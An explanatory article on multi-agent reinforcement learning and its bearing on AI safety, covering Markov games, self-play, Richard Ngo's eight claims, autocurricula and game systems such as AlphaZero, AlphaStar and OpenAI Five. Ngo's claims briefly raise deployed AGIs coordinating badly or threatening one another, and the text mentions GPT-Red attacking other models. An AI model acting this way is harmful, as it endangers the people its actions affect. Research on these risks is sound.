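# Multi-agent training as a route to advanced AI, and what it means for safety

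## What is multi-agent training, and how does it differ from training one agent?

Multi-agent training means training an AI system among other agents, which are usually learning at the same time. The others can be rivals, partners or a bit of both. The practice is decades old in games. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, learned by playing against itself. More recently, developers have applied multi-agent training to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Understanding AI's article *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reported that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, according to Noam Brown, who described the practice in 2026. Brown is a researcher at the company and earlier worked on programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy.

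Interest in the safety of multi-agent training comes largely from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who argued in 2020 and 2021 that it is one of the most likely ways to build general AI and one of the most dangerous. His argument uses some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error.

### One learner

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and it could be a robot, a video-game character or a chatbot. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action using its policy, a rule that is now usually a neural network. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the outcome. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the loop repeats. The goal is to maximize the total reward over an episode (one whole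 attempt at the task), so the best action sometimes earns less reward now but leads to more later.

The same loop applies to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds more text, and the reward may come only at the end, for instance if a finished program passes its tests.

The standard mathematical model for training one agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function. The model assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning that the transition and reward functions do not change over time. An action that worked well on average in a given state will therefore keep working well on average in that state. Under this assumption, some algorithms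 provably find the best policy. One is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. Its estimates converge on the right values if it tries every action in every state often enough, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*.

### Several learners

Lloyd Shapley introduced the multi-agent version, called a stochastic game or Markov game, in 1953. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) lists its parts: a number of agents $N$, a shared set of states, a set of actions for each agent, one transition function, and a separate reward function for each agent. The important difference from the single-agent version is that transitions and rewards depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. In most versions, the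 agents act simultaneously, so none can see the others' current moves before choosing its own. The number of joint actions also grows quickly as agents are added. If each agent has 10 possible actions, there are $10^N$ joint actions.

Now take the position of a single agent, $i$. It knows its own action and wants to know what will happen next. Murphy gives the answer as follows:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

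Here $a_{-i}$ is one combination of actions by every agent except $i$, and $\pi_j$ is the policy of agent $j$. The first factor in the sum is the chance that the world moves to $s'$ given that combination. The product is the chance that the other agents choose that combination, assuming they choose independently. Summing over all combinations gives an average over the other agents' policies. Because $T_i$ depends on those policies, it can change whenever another agent learns, even if the rules of the world, $T$, never do, and this is called non-stationarity.

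Rewards average in the same way. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, an agent B that always plays paper has an expected reward equal to the chance that its opponent, agent A, plays rock minus the chance that A plays scissors. B's expected reward per round is +1 if A always plays rock, falls to 0 once A learns to play rock and scissors equally often, and drops to −1 if A switches entirely to scissors. B's reward changes even though its policy and the rules stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this as the fundamental challenge that separates multi-agent from single-agent learning.

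Multi-agent training also changes what it means for a policy to be best. A single agent in a stationary environment has a best policy, but an agent among others has only a best response to their current policies, which may change as they find best responses of their own. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, and two naive learners can cycle around it indefinitely.

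Under non-stationarity, the proofs for single-agent algorithms no longer apply, and a learner that treats the other agents as part of the environment may never converge. Such learners can still perform acceptably, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, so it takes experiments to find out whether training fails. One partial remedy, which Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is the centralised critic, a second network that judges actions during training. The critic receives every agent's observations and actions, so a change in another agent's behaviour no longer looks like an unexplained change in the world. Each agent's own policy uses only local information, so the agents can run without the critic after training.

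Credit assignment gets harder too. A single agent learning chess has to work out which of its moves deserve credit for a win. Agents that share a reward also have to work out whose moves earned it. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, two agents collect resources on a grid and share a reward of +1 for each one. Suppose agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks up another. The team reward is positive, so the training may strengthen A's tendency to walk away.

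### Rivals, partners and mixtures

The type of game depends on how the agents' rewards relate to one another. In a purely competitive, or zero-sum, game, the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. In a purely cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. All other games are mixed, or general-sum, with some room for both common gain and conflict.

Mixed games include social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all would do better if all cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two suspects each choose between staying silent and implicating the other. In Murphy's version, both serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both talk. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Talking shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, from one year to nothing or from five years to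 three. Both therefore talk and serve three years, instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent. If a developer gives every agent its own reward in such a game, each agent can learn its task well and the group can still reach an outcome that nobody wanted.

### Where the other agents come from

The simplest way to give an agent opponents is self-play, which means training it against current or past copies of itself. In a symmetrical game such as chess, one network can play both sides if the program swaps the two players' pieces in its input before each turn. The opponent then counts as part of the environment, so an ordinary single-agent algorithm can train the network. Because the opponent improves as fast as the learner, self-play produces an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that keeps pace with the agent's skill.

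TD-Gammon trained only against the latest version of itself. An agent trained this way can end up playing the same game repeatedly, but the dice in backgammon supplied enough variety. Papoudakis and colleagues note that later systems, including those for Go, stored old versions of the network and drew opponents from among them. Self-play has been proven to converge in two-player zero-sum games with no hidden information. In poker, where players hide their cards, or in games that mix cooperation and competition, it can cycle through strategies without converging and produce a policy that a new opponent can exploit.

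Some authors use the word more loosely, for any training in which the agents share a learning algorithm. OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model that searches for security flaws in other models, seems to fit this looser use. It trained against defender models that were learning to block its attacks, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. The attacker and defenders improved together but had different jobs.

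To train agents against a wider range of opponents, a developer can keep a population of different policies and train new ones against a mixture of them. Murphy illustrates one such method, policy space response oracles, with rock-paper-scissors. One player starts with a policy that only plays rock, the other with one that only plays paper. In each round, the method computes the best mixture of each side's existing policies, then adds a new policy that does well against the opponent's mixture. The first player gains scissors and the second gains rock. By the fifth round, both have all three moves and play them equally often, which no opponent can exploit.

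A team is a group of agents that work towards a joint result. The members may be copies of one model or specialists with different roles. Teams of language models often have an orchestrator that divides up the task and subagents that each carry out a part.

### Training together and running together

In multi-agent training, an algorithm adjusts an agent's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that fix its policy, using experience that is affected by the other agents' behaviour. Much of the recent news about AI agents concerns groups of finished models, which is different because running them together doesn't change their weights. A language model in such a group can still react to messages from the other models during a run, but it carries nothing over to the next run unless somebody stores the messages or trains it on them.

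A test in the video game Minecraft is an example of running agents together rather than training them together. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* that researchers gave 50 agents, apparently all copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, three hours to build a thriving civilization. The colony survived but never flourished, and at one point four agents spent 11 minutes appointing someone to handle a single piece of fertiliser. The test is evidence of how that model behaves in a large group, but not of how training in a group would change it or how much of the bureaucracy came from its earlier training.

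Many commercial "multi-agent" products are even further from a Markov game. Murphy points out that the agents in a typical workflow are one language model given several different prompts, and that people plan how work passes between them. The agents have no separate rewards to maximise, and he regards them as modules of a single larger agent. However, developers can improve such a workflow with reinforcement learning, which makes the distinction between one agent and several less clear.

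OpenAI has both trained agents to cooperate and run large groups of them, which makes the two easy to confuse. Brown described training in which models are given tools to message each other and encouraged to reach objectives together. In September 2026, OpenAI also announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Earlier training with other agents may have made that run possible, but the number of agents in it doesn't measure how much multi-agent training took place. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, treats building a swarm and training agents to work in it as separate projects.

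In an intermediate case, one agent learns among others whose policies stay fixed. This is still multi-agent training, because the learner's experience depends on the other agents. But since those agents don't change, single-agent algorithms are sufficient, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues observe.

### Ngo's eight claims

Ngo set out the safety questions in January 2021, in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad cognitive skills of the kind humans have. Four of the claims are about training:

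1. Multi-agent training is among the most likely ways to build AGI.
2. It is among the most dangerous ways to build it.
3. Standard safety techniques will not work in it.
4. It makes important new safety techniques possible.

The other four are about deployment, the use of AI systems after training:

5. The first AGIs will enter a world that already has many AI systems nearly as good.
6. AGIs will work as collectives, because a developer who has trained one has strong reasons to run many copies and let them share what they learn.
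7. Poor coordination between deployed AGIs is a major source of existential risk, even if each one serves its own user faithfully.
8. Conflict between deployed AGIs, for instance through threats, could cause suffering on a large scale.

Ngo thought every claim was worth investigating but did not believe that all of them were true as stated. He singled out the seventh because he had seen little compelling explanation of how a large group of well-aligned AIs would together cause a catastrophe. In the comments, one reader objected that claims 5 to 8 give people in AI governance reasons to care about multiple systems but don't give technical alignment researchers a reason to change their work. Ngo replied that the claims do change the problem somewhat, because someone can trust a single AI system and still be unsure about 1,000 copies of it working together.

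The first four claims, which are the subject here, are logically separate. Multi-agent training could be dangerous but unlikely, or likely but fairly harmless, and it could defeat the old safety techniques while offering new ones. Ngo thought the arguments could also apply to a single agent. In his 2020 post *Multi-agent safety*, he noted that a sufficiently complex environment could challenge one agent in much the same way as other agents do.

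### What would make it dominant?

"Among the most likely ways" is a fairly modest claim. People who expect more of multi-agent training, and think it will become the dominant route to advanced AI, could mean any of the following:

- **Compute:** it takes up most of the computing power that developers spend on training.
- **Capability:** it supplies the decisive gains, the ones a model would lack without it, whatever its share of the budget.
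- **Standard practice:** it is a normal stage in building frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a short stage of training might use little compute but still teach a model something decisive, and a stage that is routine at every laboratory might add only a little capability. Each also needs different evidence. A breakdown of training budgets would help show how much compute a stage uses, comparisons of similar models trained with and without other agents would help show how much capability it adds, and developers' own disclosures would help show whether it is standard practice. Brown's remark bears most directly on standard practice, but it covers only one company, and Brown said "sometimes". The "scaling law" that Understanding AI discusses is about the gains from spending more computing power on agents that are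 already trained, which is a separate question.

The compute sense is especially important for safety because Ngo's account of the danger assumed something close to it. He pictured a long period of multi-agent training that forms an agent's core motivations, followed by too little fine-tuning on real tasks to change them. Today's language models are instead trained first on an enormous body of human text, and are trained with other agents later, if at all. Multi-agent training could therefore become standard practice without producing the situation he described.

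## Why might interaction between agents lead to general intelligence?

Ngo's first claim is that multi-agent training is one of the most likely ways to build AGI. The argument is that a learner needs a steady supply of tasks that are hard enough to teach it something but easy enough for it to make progress. Other agents supply such tasks without anyone designing them, because each agent that improves changes what the rest have to cope with. Human intelligence seems to have grown under this kind of pressure, so the route has worked at least once. Each of these steps is open to doubt, and the conclusion is less certain than it looked when Ngo wrote, because language models learned a great deal from text without any rivals or partners.

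### The problem problem

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) at the AI company DeepMind make the argument most fully in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. On that definition, an agent that trains alone can become only as intelligent as its environments require. To get further, researchers have to build more environments, and more varied ones, which is slow work much like designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call the shortage of good environments the "problem problem".

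They illustrate this with a one-player version of the board game Go. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the stones get in each other's way, and a good plan for either player depends on what the other does. The grid is the same, but the game is now deep enough to have occupied people for millennia.

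Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that the same limit appears in the data an agent learns from. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so in principle the data never runs out. But in a small, unchanging world, the agent settles into repeating the same actions in the same states, and its data stops containing anything new. A very large world causes a different problem. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the agent already shows occasionally, and an agent that starts out acting more or less at random may practically never stumble on a long, complicated behaviour that earns a reward.

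Agents learn more easily from opponents of similar skill. A beginner that trains only against a grandmaster never wins, so it never gets a reward to learn from. Two beginners can each win some games, and they stay well matched as they improve, so they can reach a level that neither could have reached by starting against an expert.

### New tasks from rivals

Leibo and colleagues define a "challenge" as a change in how good an agent's policy is compared with the alternatives. An opponent can create one by finding a counter to the agent's usual strategy or by leaving a new opening. An autocurriculum is a sequence of such challenges.

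A single agent usually has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and looking for something better. An agent among adapting rivals can learn new behavior just by doing what seems best, because the rivals keep changing what is best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

Even a few strategies can produce many learning problems, because an agent has to learn how to carry out a strategy as well as which one to choose. For example, a capture-the-flag team that has decided to defend its base still has to learn where to stand, when to chase and when to turn back. If its opponents switch from attacking head-on to sneaking around the side, defending may still be the right choice, but the team has to learn new movements.

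Rivals can also create tasks for each other without fighting, by using up resources. In Malthusian reinforcement learning, a population of agents grows when its policy succeeds. The resulting crowding makes the current strategy less rewarding, which pushes agents to try others. Leibo and colleagues report that this got agents out of mediocre solutions where the best single-agent methods stayed stuck.

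### New tasks from partners

Cooperation generates tasks differently, because holding a group together is hard. For example, when many crews share a fishery, each keeps all the profit from its extra catch, but every crew loses when the stock shrinks. This is a social dilemma, and no crew can solve it alone, because one crew's restraint barely affects the stock.

A rule that penalises overfishing could solve the problem by changing each boat's incentives. But somebody then has to watch the boats and impose the penalties, and every crew would prefer to leave that work to the others, which is a new social dilemma. If the fleet hires guards, it needs a way to stop them from taking bribes. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solutions to social dilemmas generally create new problems in this way, and that the resulting series of problems could grow steadily in scope and complexity.

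There is less evidence for this half of the argument than for arms races, which had already produced strong players of several games. The paper cites one simulation in which some agents learned to punish others that took too much from a shared resource, and describes this as a hint of an institution emerging. It also says that researchers still have to formalise and test whether solved dilemmas always produce new ones.

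### Skills that nobody rewards directly

Ngo took up the idea in *Multi-agent safety* and also predicted what the agents would learn. He imagines a large simulated world in which agents compete for virtual food, the only thing that earns a reward. To gather more food, they might work out theories of the simulated physics, form coalitions or invent ways to communicate. The researchers reward food, which doesn't matter to them in itself, because a computer can count it easily. Nobody knows how to recognise and reward a good theory or a new form of communication as it begins to develop.

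Ngo expects AGI to come from long multi-agent training followed by short fine-tuning, and he models this on human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, and in the process humans acquired abstract thought, long-term memory and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). Almost none of today's jobs existed in the ancestral environment, yet a person can learn one in a few years, which corresponds to the fine-tuning.

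The food example is a thought experiment. A simple reward often has a simple solution, so the agents might find an efficient way to forage and learn nothing more. Whether they go on to learn physics and coalition-building depends on whether the pressure from other agents continues and whether those skills are the easiest way to respond.

### Social intelligence and culture

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, a theory about primates, gives one reason to expect this pressure to favour general thinking. It holds that large brains evolved largely to deal with other members of the group. An animal that predicts its companions well can outmanoeuvre them, and one with more complicated behaviour is harder to predict, so each improvement raises the standard for everyone else. Long relationships make this more demanding. If animals return favours, some can gain by cheating, so it becomes useful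 to detect cheats, and then to evade detection. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think this process could in principle continue indefinitely, but in animals the brain's size and energy needs limit it.

Language and culture relaxed that limit by letting people store knowledge in a community instead of in one head. The second half of Ngo's case in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* is that cooperation made language useful, and language let people accumulate skills over generations. Brown, who led OpenAI's multi-agent team, made a similar argument in the 2025 Latent Space podcast interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that cavemen were anatomically the same as people now but couldn't build semiconductors or nuclear reactors. He attributed the difference to thousands of years in which billions of people cooperated and competed. Brown regards current AI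 systems as the cavemen of AI and expects far more from billions of them building a civilization of their own.

But Brown's comparison isn't obviously an argument for multi-agent training. If the cavemen had the same brains, the gain came from accumulated knowledge and institutions, not from better learners. The closest AI equivalent might be a large group of trained models that share a library but whose weights never change. The interviewer asked Brown whether the models would save their skills or retrain on the new knowledge, and he declined to say. The comparison supports multi-agent training only if developers use what the group produces to train its members, or if models need training with others before they can work together well.

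Ngo expressed a similar reservation in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that people underrate cultural evolution as a source of human intelligence, but also that one system, in which training adjusts all the parts to fit one another, is likely to be much more efficient than many separate systems working together.

### How much human evolution proves

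Human evolution shows that a process with many interacting agents can produce general intelligence, but not how often such a process succeeds. Ngo explained why in another post from 2020, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. Only generally intelligent beings can wonder how they became intelligent, so they will always find that their own environment produced general intelligence. They would find this whether nearly every such environment did so or only one in a billion.

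Our ancestors had more than rivals and partners to help them become intelligent. Ngo's list of other things that may have helped includes dexterous fingers, vocal ability, sharp senses, a long childhood and the calories in cooked meat. If general intelligence needed most of these at once, putting more agents into a simulation won't be enough. Ngo expects that most other species would not get as far as advanced mathematics even if they had as many neurons as humans, with no added weight or energy use, and their brains evolved for a hundred million years or so. Nobody can run that experiment, but wolves and chimpanzees also have rivals and partners and have not developed general intelligence. Leibo and colleagues concede that nothing in their account of autocurricula applies only to humans.

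Cooperation can make individuals less intelligent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that when groups become very tightly integrated, their members tend to become simpler. Social insects have specialised castes with reduced brains, and domesticated mammals have smaller brains than their wild relatives. An ant colony solves problems that no single ant could, and training AI agents for teamwork might likewise produce a capable group of limited agents.

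Evolution also worked on vast populations over many millions of years, which a developer can't repeat in full. Researchers can design the environment, but to save much time they need to know which features of the original mattered. Ngo thinks that our understanding of human evolution is too incomplete for that. The human case is still a good reason to take the route seriously, though it tells us little about how likely the route is to succeed or how many resources it would take.

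### Arms races that cycle or stall

Adapting opponents don't always produce new tasks. Agents can instead cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. This can happen even in complicated games if agents forget how to beat strategies that have gone out of use, because an old strategy can then win again. This is one reason developers keep old versions of an agent as opponents. In games with few strategies, the agents may also settle into an equilibrium and stop changing.

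Leibo and colleagues suggest that autocurricula will "perhaps not" generate enough variety to solve the problem problem. They think humans escaped the cycles because culture gave them an exceptionally long memory. A group that remembers what it has already tried can build on old discoveries instead of repeating them. On this view, a population of learners needs some equivalent of culture before competition can produce anything new.

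Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are more specific about the limits. They write that in two-player zero-sum games, the range of sensible policies narrows as the players improve, until only a few remain that beat one another in a cycle. They expect more from games with several players and mixed interests, but say that multi-agent algorithms still fail there at "compounding innovation", in which each discovery makes further discoveries possible. Imitation can also hold back innovation. If inventing takes a lot of effort, agents do better by copying, so fewer of them invent and there is less worth copying.

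A task can also be difficult without requiring general intelligence. Narrow systems turned out to be enough for chess, Go and StarCraft, each of which people once thought would require broad intelligence. Ngo concludes that neural networks become very good at exactly what their training rewards. Even if a Go program always faces a rival that challenges it, it will learn only Go. So the argument works only if the agents' world is rich enough that competing well requires many kinds of skill. Somebody still has to build that world, so competition reduces the problem problem but doesn't eliminate it.

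### One agent in a rich world

If someone has to build a rich environment anyway, a single agent might be able to learn from it without other agents, as Ngo granted. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, such as having a program make the environment harder as the agent improves, or giving the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which works as a kind of curiosity.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues reply that the designer still has to decide which direction the agent should explore in. Rivals remove the need for that decision, because the useful direction is whatever helps the agent beat them. This advantage is smaller if beating them takes tricks that matter only inside the game.

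*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives a more recent version of the argument, saying that learning stops in traditional single-agent training once the agent has mastered its task. That is true of one fixed task, but it is much less of a problem for an agent with a very large collection of tasks, many of them far beyond its current ability. One reader of Ngo's post on environments made a similar objection, that AI researchers were nowhere near running out of unsolved tasks. Ngo replied that they might still progress much faster with tasks better suited to general intelligence. The same disagreement continues over language models. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* mostly dismisses the idea that better training environments will make AI progress faster than its existing trend.

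### What language models inherit from text

The success of language models is probably the most serious problem for Ngo's first claim. Humans had to develop language from nothing, which a commenter on his post pointed out is awkward because speaking and understanding are each useful only if somebody else does the other. A language model skips this stage by learning to predict text that people have already written, including their arguments, negotiations, lies, jokes and scientific theories. In effect, the model receives the results of the human autocurriculum without going through it.

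Ngo wrote in the post that an AI trained on gigabytes of text won't need to derive language from scratch. In the comments, he agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a reason to think environments mattered less than he had believed. He still found it plausible that progress from text prediction alone would level off before a model could reason well.

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind until 2020, recalled on the podcast Manifold that the company, by contrast, did very little work on language at the time because its leaders believed that intelligence required experience in a real or simulated body. Its multi-agent team held this view most strongly and hoped to extend the success of self-play in Go to agents interacting in richer worlds.

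Both sides turned out to be partly right. Brown told Latent Space that in 2021 he, too, doubted that training larger models on more text would be enough. He thought they would also need a general method of reasoning, which he expected to take a long time to develop. By late 2023, he was convinced that OpenAI had found one. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length before answering. Text prediction did need a supplement, but a society of agents wasn't the only option, because a developer can train a single model this way by rewarding it for correct answers.

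*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 often reason through a debate between perspectives with different personalities and expertise. In controlled experiments, the researchers took base models, which had learned from text but had no training in reasoning, and rewarded them only for correct answers, yet their reasoning still became more conversational. Models first trained on conversations also improved considerably faster than models first trained on monologues. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which discusses the same research, concludes that robust reasoning is a social process even inside a single mind.

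Even if that is true, the finding mostly weakens the case for multi-agent training. It suggests that debate helps a model think, but also that a model can learn to debate without training alongside other agents. The base models presumably learned this pattern from human conversations in their training text. Other agents were therefore necessary, but they were people, and their part ended before the training began.

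### The limits of a fixed stock of text

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose that new training data should come from agents that compete and cooperate. They argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data can learn only the relationships it contains. For example, they say an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, in which light passing through two narrow openings forms a pattern of bright and dark bands. They expect human writing to become the bottleneck as language models outpace the people who produce it. Models can't simply generate the replacement data themselves, because a model that trains naively on its own output gradually loses the rarer kinds of example.

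Brown said that before the reasoning models, researchers at OpenAI expected to hit a "data wall" sooner than they ran out of computing power, and that many of them valued reinforcement learning mainly as a way to learn more from limited data.

The reply shows that a model needs new data to go beyond what people have written, but not that the data has to come from other agents. In the double-slit experiment, for example, the evidence came from a beam of light. A single agent could have found the result by running the experiment, while many agents that had read the same books could have argued about light for years without learning it. In mathematics and programming, a model can produce new attempts and learn from a proof checker or a set of tests, neither of which needs to adapt. Copies of a model that only talk to one another and then train on the transcripts could lose the rarer examples,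 just as a single model does when it trains on its own output, unless something outside the conversation separates good ideas from bad ones.

Other agents are hardest to replace in training when the task is to deal with them, as in negotiation or defending a computer network. Text about how past opponents behaved can't include a new opponent's response to a move nobody has made before.

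## What did multi-agent training achieve in games, and where did it stop?

Games were a natural place to test multi-agent training because they come with opponents or team-mates, the rules determine who wins, and a computer can play millions of rounds in a day. Between 2017 and 2019, programs from DeepMind and OpenAI that trained this way matched or surpassed top human players in several games. But each program could play only the game it had trained on, and some of the strongest later turned out to have weaknesses that a human beginner wouldn't have.

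### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. A neural network looks at a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result. The network starts with random weights, so at first its output is worthless. Training then repeats the following loop:

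1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, with the same network on both sides.
2. Before each move, it runs a search that simulates many continuations. The search favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far and that it hasn't yet tried often. Moves that hold up well get more simulations, and the share each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's own. AlphaZero chooses its move from these.
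3. When the game ends, the rules give a result. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to those of the search, and its predictions get closer to the actual result.

The updated network then plays the next games. Because it is slightly stronger, it guides the search better, and the search gives it better moves to learn from.

In mathematical terms, the third step reduces this quantity:

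$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the network's prediction. If the network predicts 0.2, a slight advantage, and the player loses, the first term is $(-1 - 0.2)^2 = 1.44$. A correct prediction would make it zero. The second term compares the search's move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, with the network's, $\mathbf{p}$. If the search gives two moves 80% and 20% but the network gives each 50%, the term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of about 0.50 when the network also gives 80% and 20%. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, $\theta$.

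AlphaZero's search largely avoids the credit assignment problem because it gives the network something to learn from every move. In *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo (AlphaZero's predecessor), the host contrasts this with language models, where a simple form of reinforcement learning has to work out which of more than 100,000 pieces of text led to the right answer. AlphaZero can search this way because the rules of chess let a computer work out the exact position after any sequence of moves.

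Using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a leading shogi program, in under two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by better selecting which moves to consider.

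### Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play rewards a new version of an agent for beating the version it trains against. If skill is transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, each new version also beats all the older ones. Many games are not transitive. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the company's program for the video game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem.

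Suppose version 1 of an agent always plays rock. Version 2 learns to play paper against it, version 3 learns scissors to beat version 2, and version 4 learns rock to beat version 3. Version 4 is now identical to version 1 and loses to version 2, but a developer who compared only neighbouring versions would see steady progress, because each version always beats the one before it.

Fictitious self-play, one remedy, trains each new version against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. Version 2 still plays paper, but version 3 faces an opponent that plays rock half the time and paper the other half. Scissors would win half its games and lose half, for an average score of 0. Paper would win half and draw half, for an average of +0.5, so version 3 also plays paper. Scissors becomes as good as paper once paper makes up two-thirds of the mixture, and rock becomes worthwhile again once scissors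 is common enough. Each version may still play only one move, but the mixture approaches the equilibrium of one-third each.

StarCraft II has the same problem on a much larger scale. Players build armies, and each type of army is strong against some types and weak against others. An agent that gets good at one type may stop using the others and then forget how to beat them. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents.

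### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's answer was to train a league of agents with different jobs. The idea came from how people practise. A friend who helps a player prepare doesn't need to be good against everyone, only to keep attacking that player's weak points. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe these types of agent:

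- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play against themselves and against past members of the league, and they more often meet the opponents that beat them.
- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for flaws in them.
- League exploiters play against all past members of the league and look for strategies that the whole league handles badly.

The league periodically stores a frozen copy of each agent as a future opponent. It also resets exploiters to their starting point, which makes them more likely to find new strategies. An exploiter's strategy may be easy to beat, but it is still useful if it exposes a weakness that the main agents then have to fix.

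The league had 12 agents: a main agent and a main exploiter for each of the game's three races (playable factions with different units), plus six league exploiters. Training ran for 44 days, with 32 specialised chips per agent, and created almost 900 distinct players. The final main agents played anonymously on the game's official server. They reached Grandmaster, the highest tier, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

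Smaller experiments with one map and one race give some idea of what the league added. Main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play reached 1,519 but forgot more. Their lowest win rate against any of their past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents that also practised against old opponents.

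AlphaStar also depended heavily on data from human players. It chooses from about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and receives the result of a game only after thousands of steps. An agent that can fight well on the ground would get worse if it started building aircraft before it could use them, so trial and error would rarely discover a good air strategy. DeepMind therefore first trained the agents to imitate recorded human games, which already put them above 84% of human players, and penalised them during league training for straying too far from human play. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of only 149. The league improved and combined strategies, many of which people had already discovered.

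### OpenAI Five

OpenAI chose Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players can't see most of the map, and a game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the program makes roughly 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a fairly simple training scheme in which the system, OpenAI Five, played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Five copies of one network controlled the team's five characters, known as heroes.

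The project stood out for its size. Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, equivalent to running a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second for 770 days. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In almost 44% of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, often because it was losing. OpenAI Five lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

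OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without some items. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. The goal was to win, but the reward also counted intermediate successes such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues say these extra signals were important for training. Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five didn't learn from records of human games, but its designers still put some of their own knowledge of the game into the reward.

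### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment comes closest to the autocurriculum argument because it tested whether competition could produce complex behaviour from a very simple game, whereas chess and Dota 2 already had deep strategies before any AI played them. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

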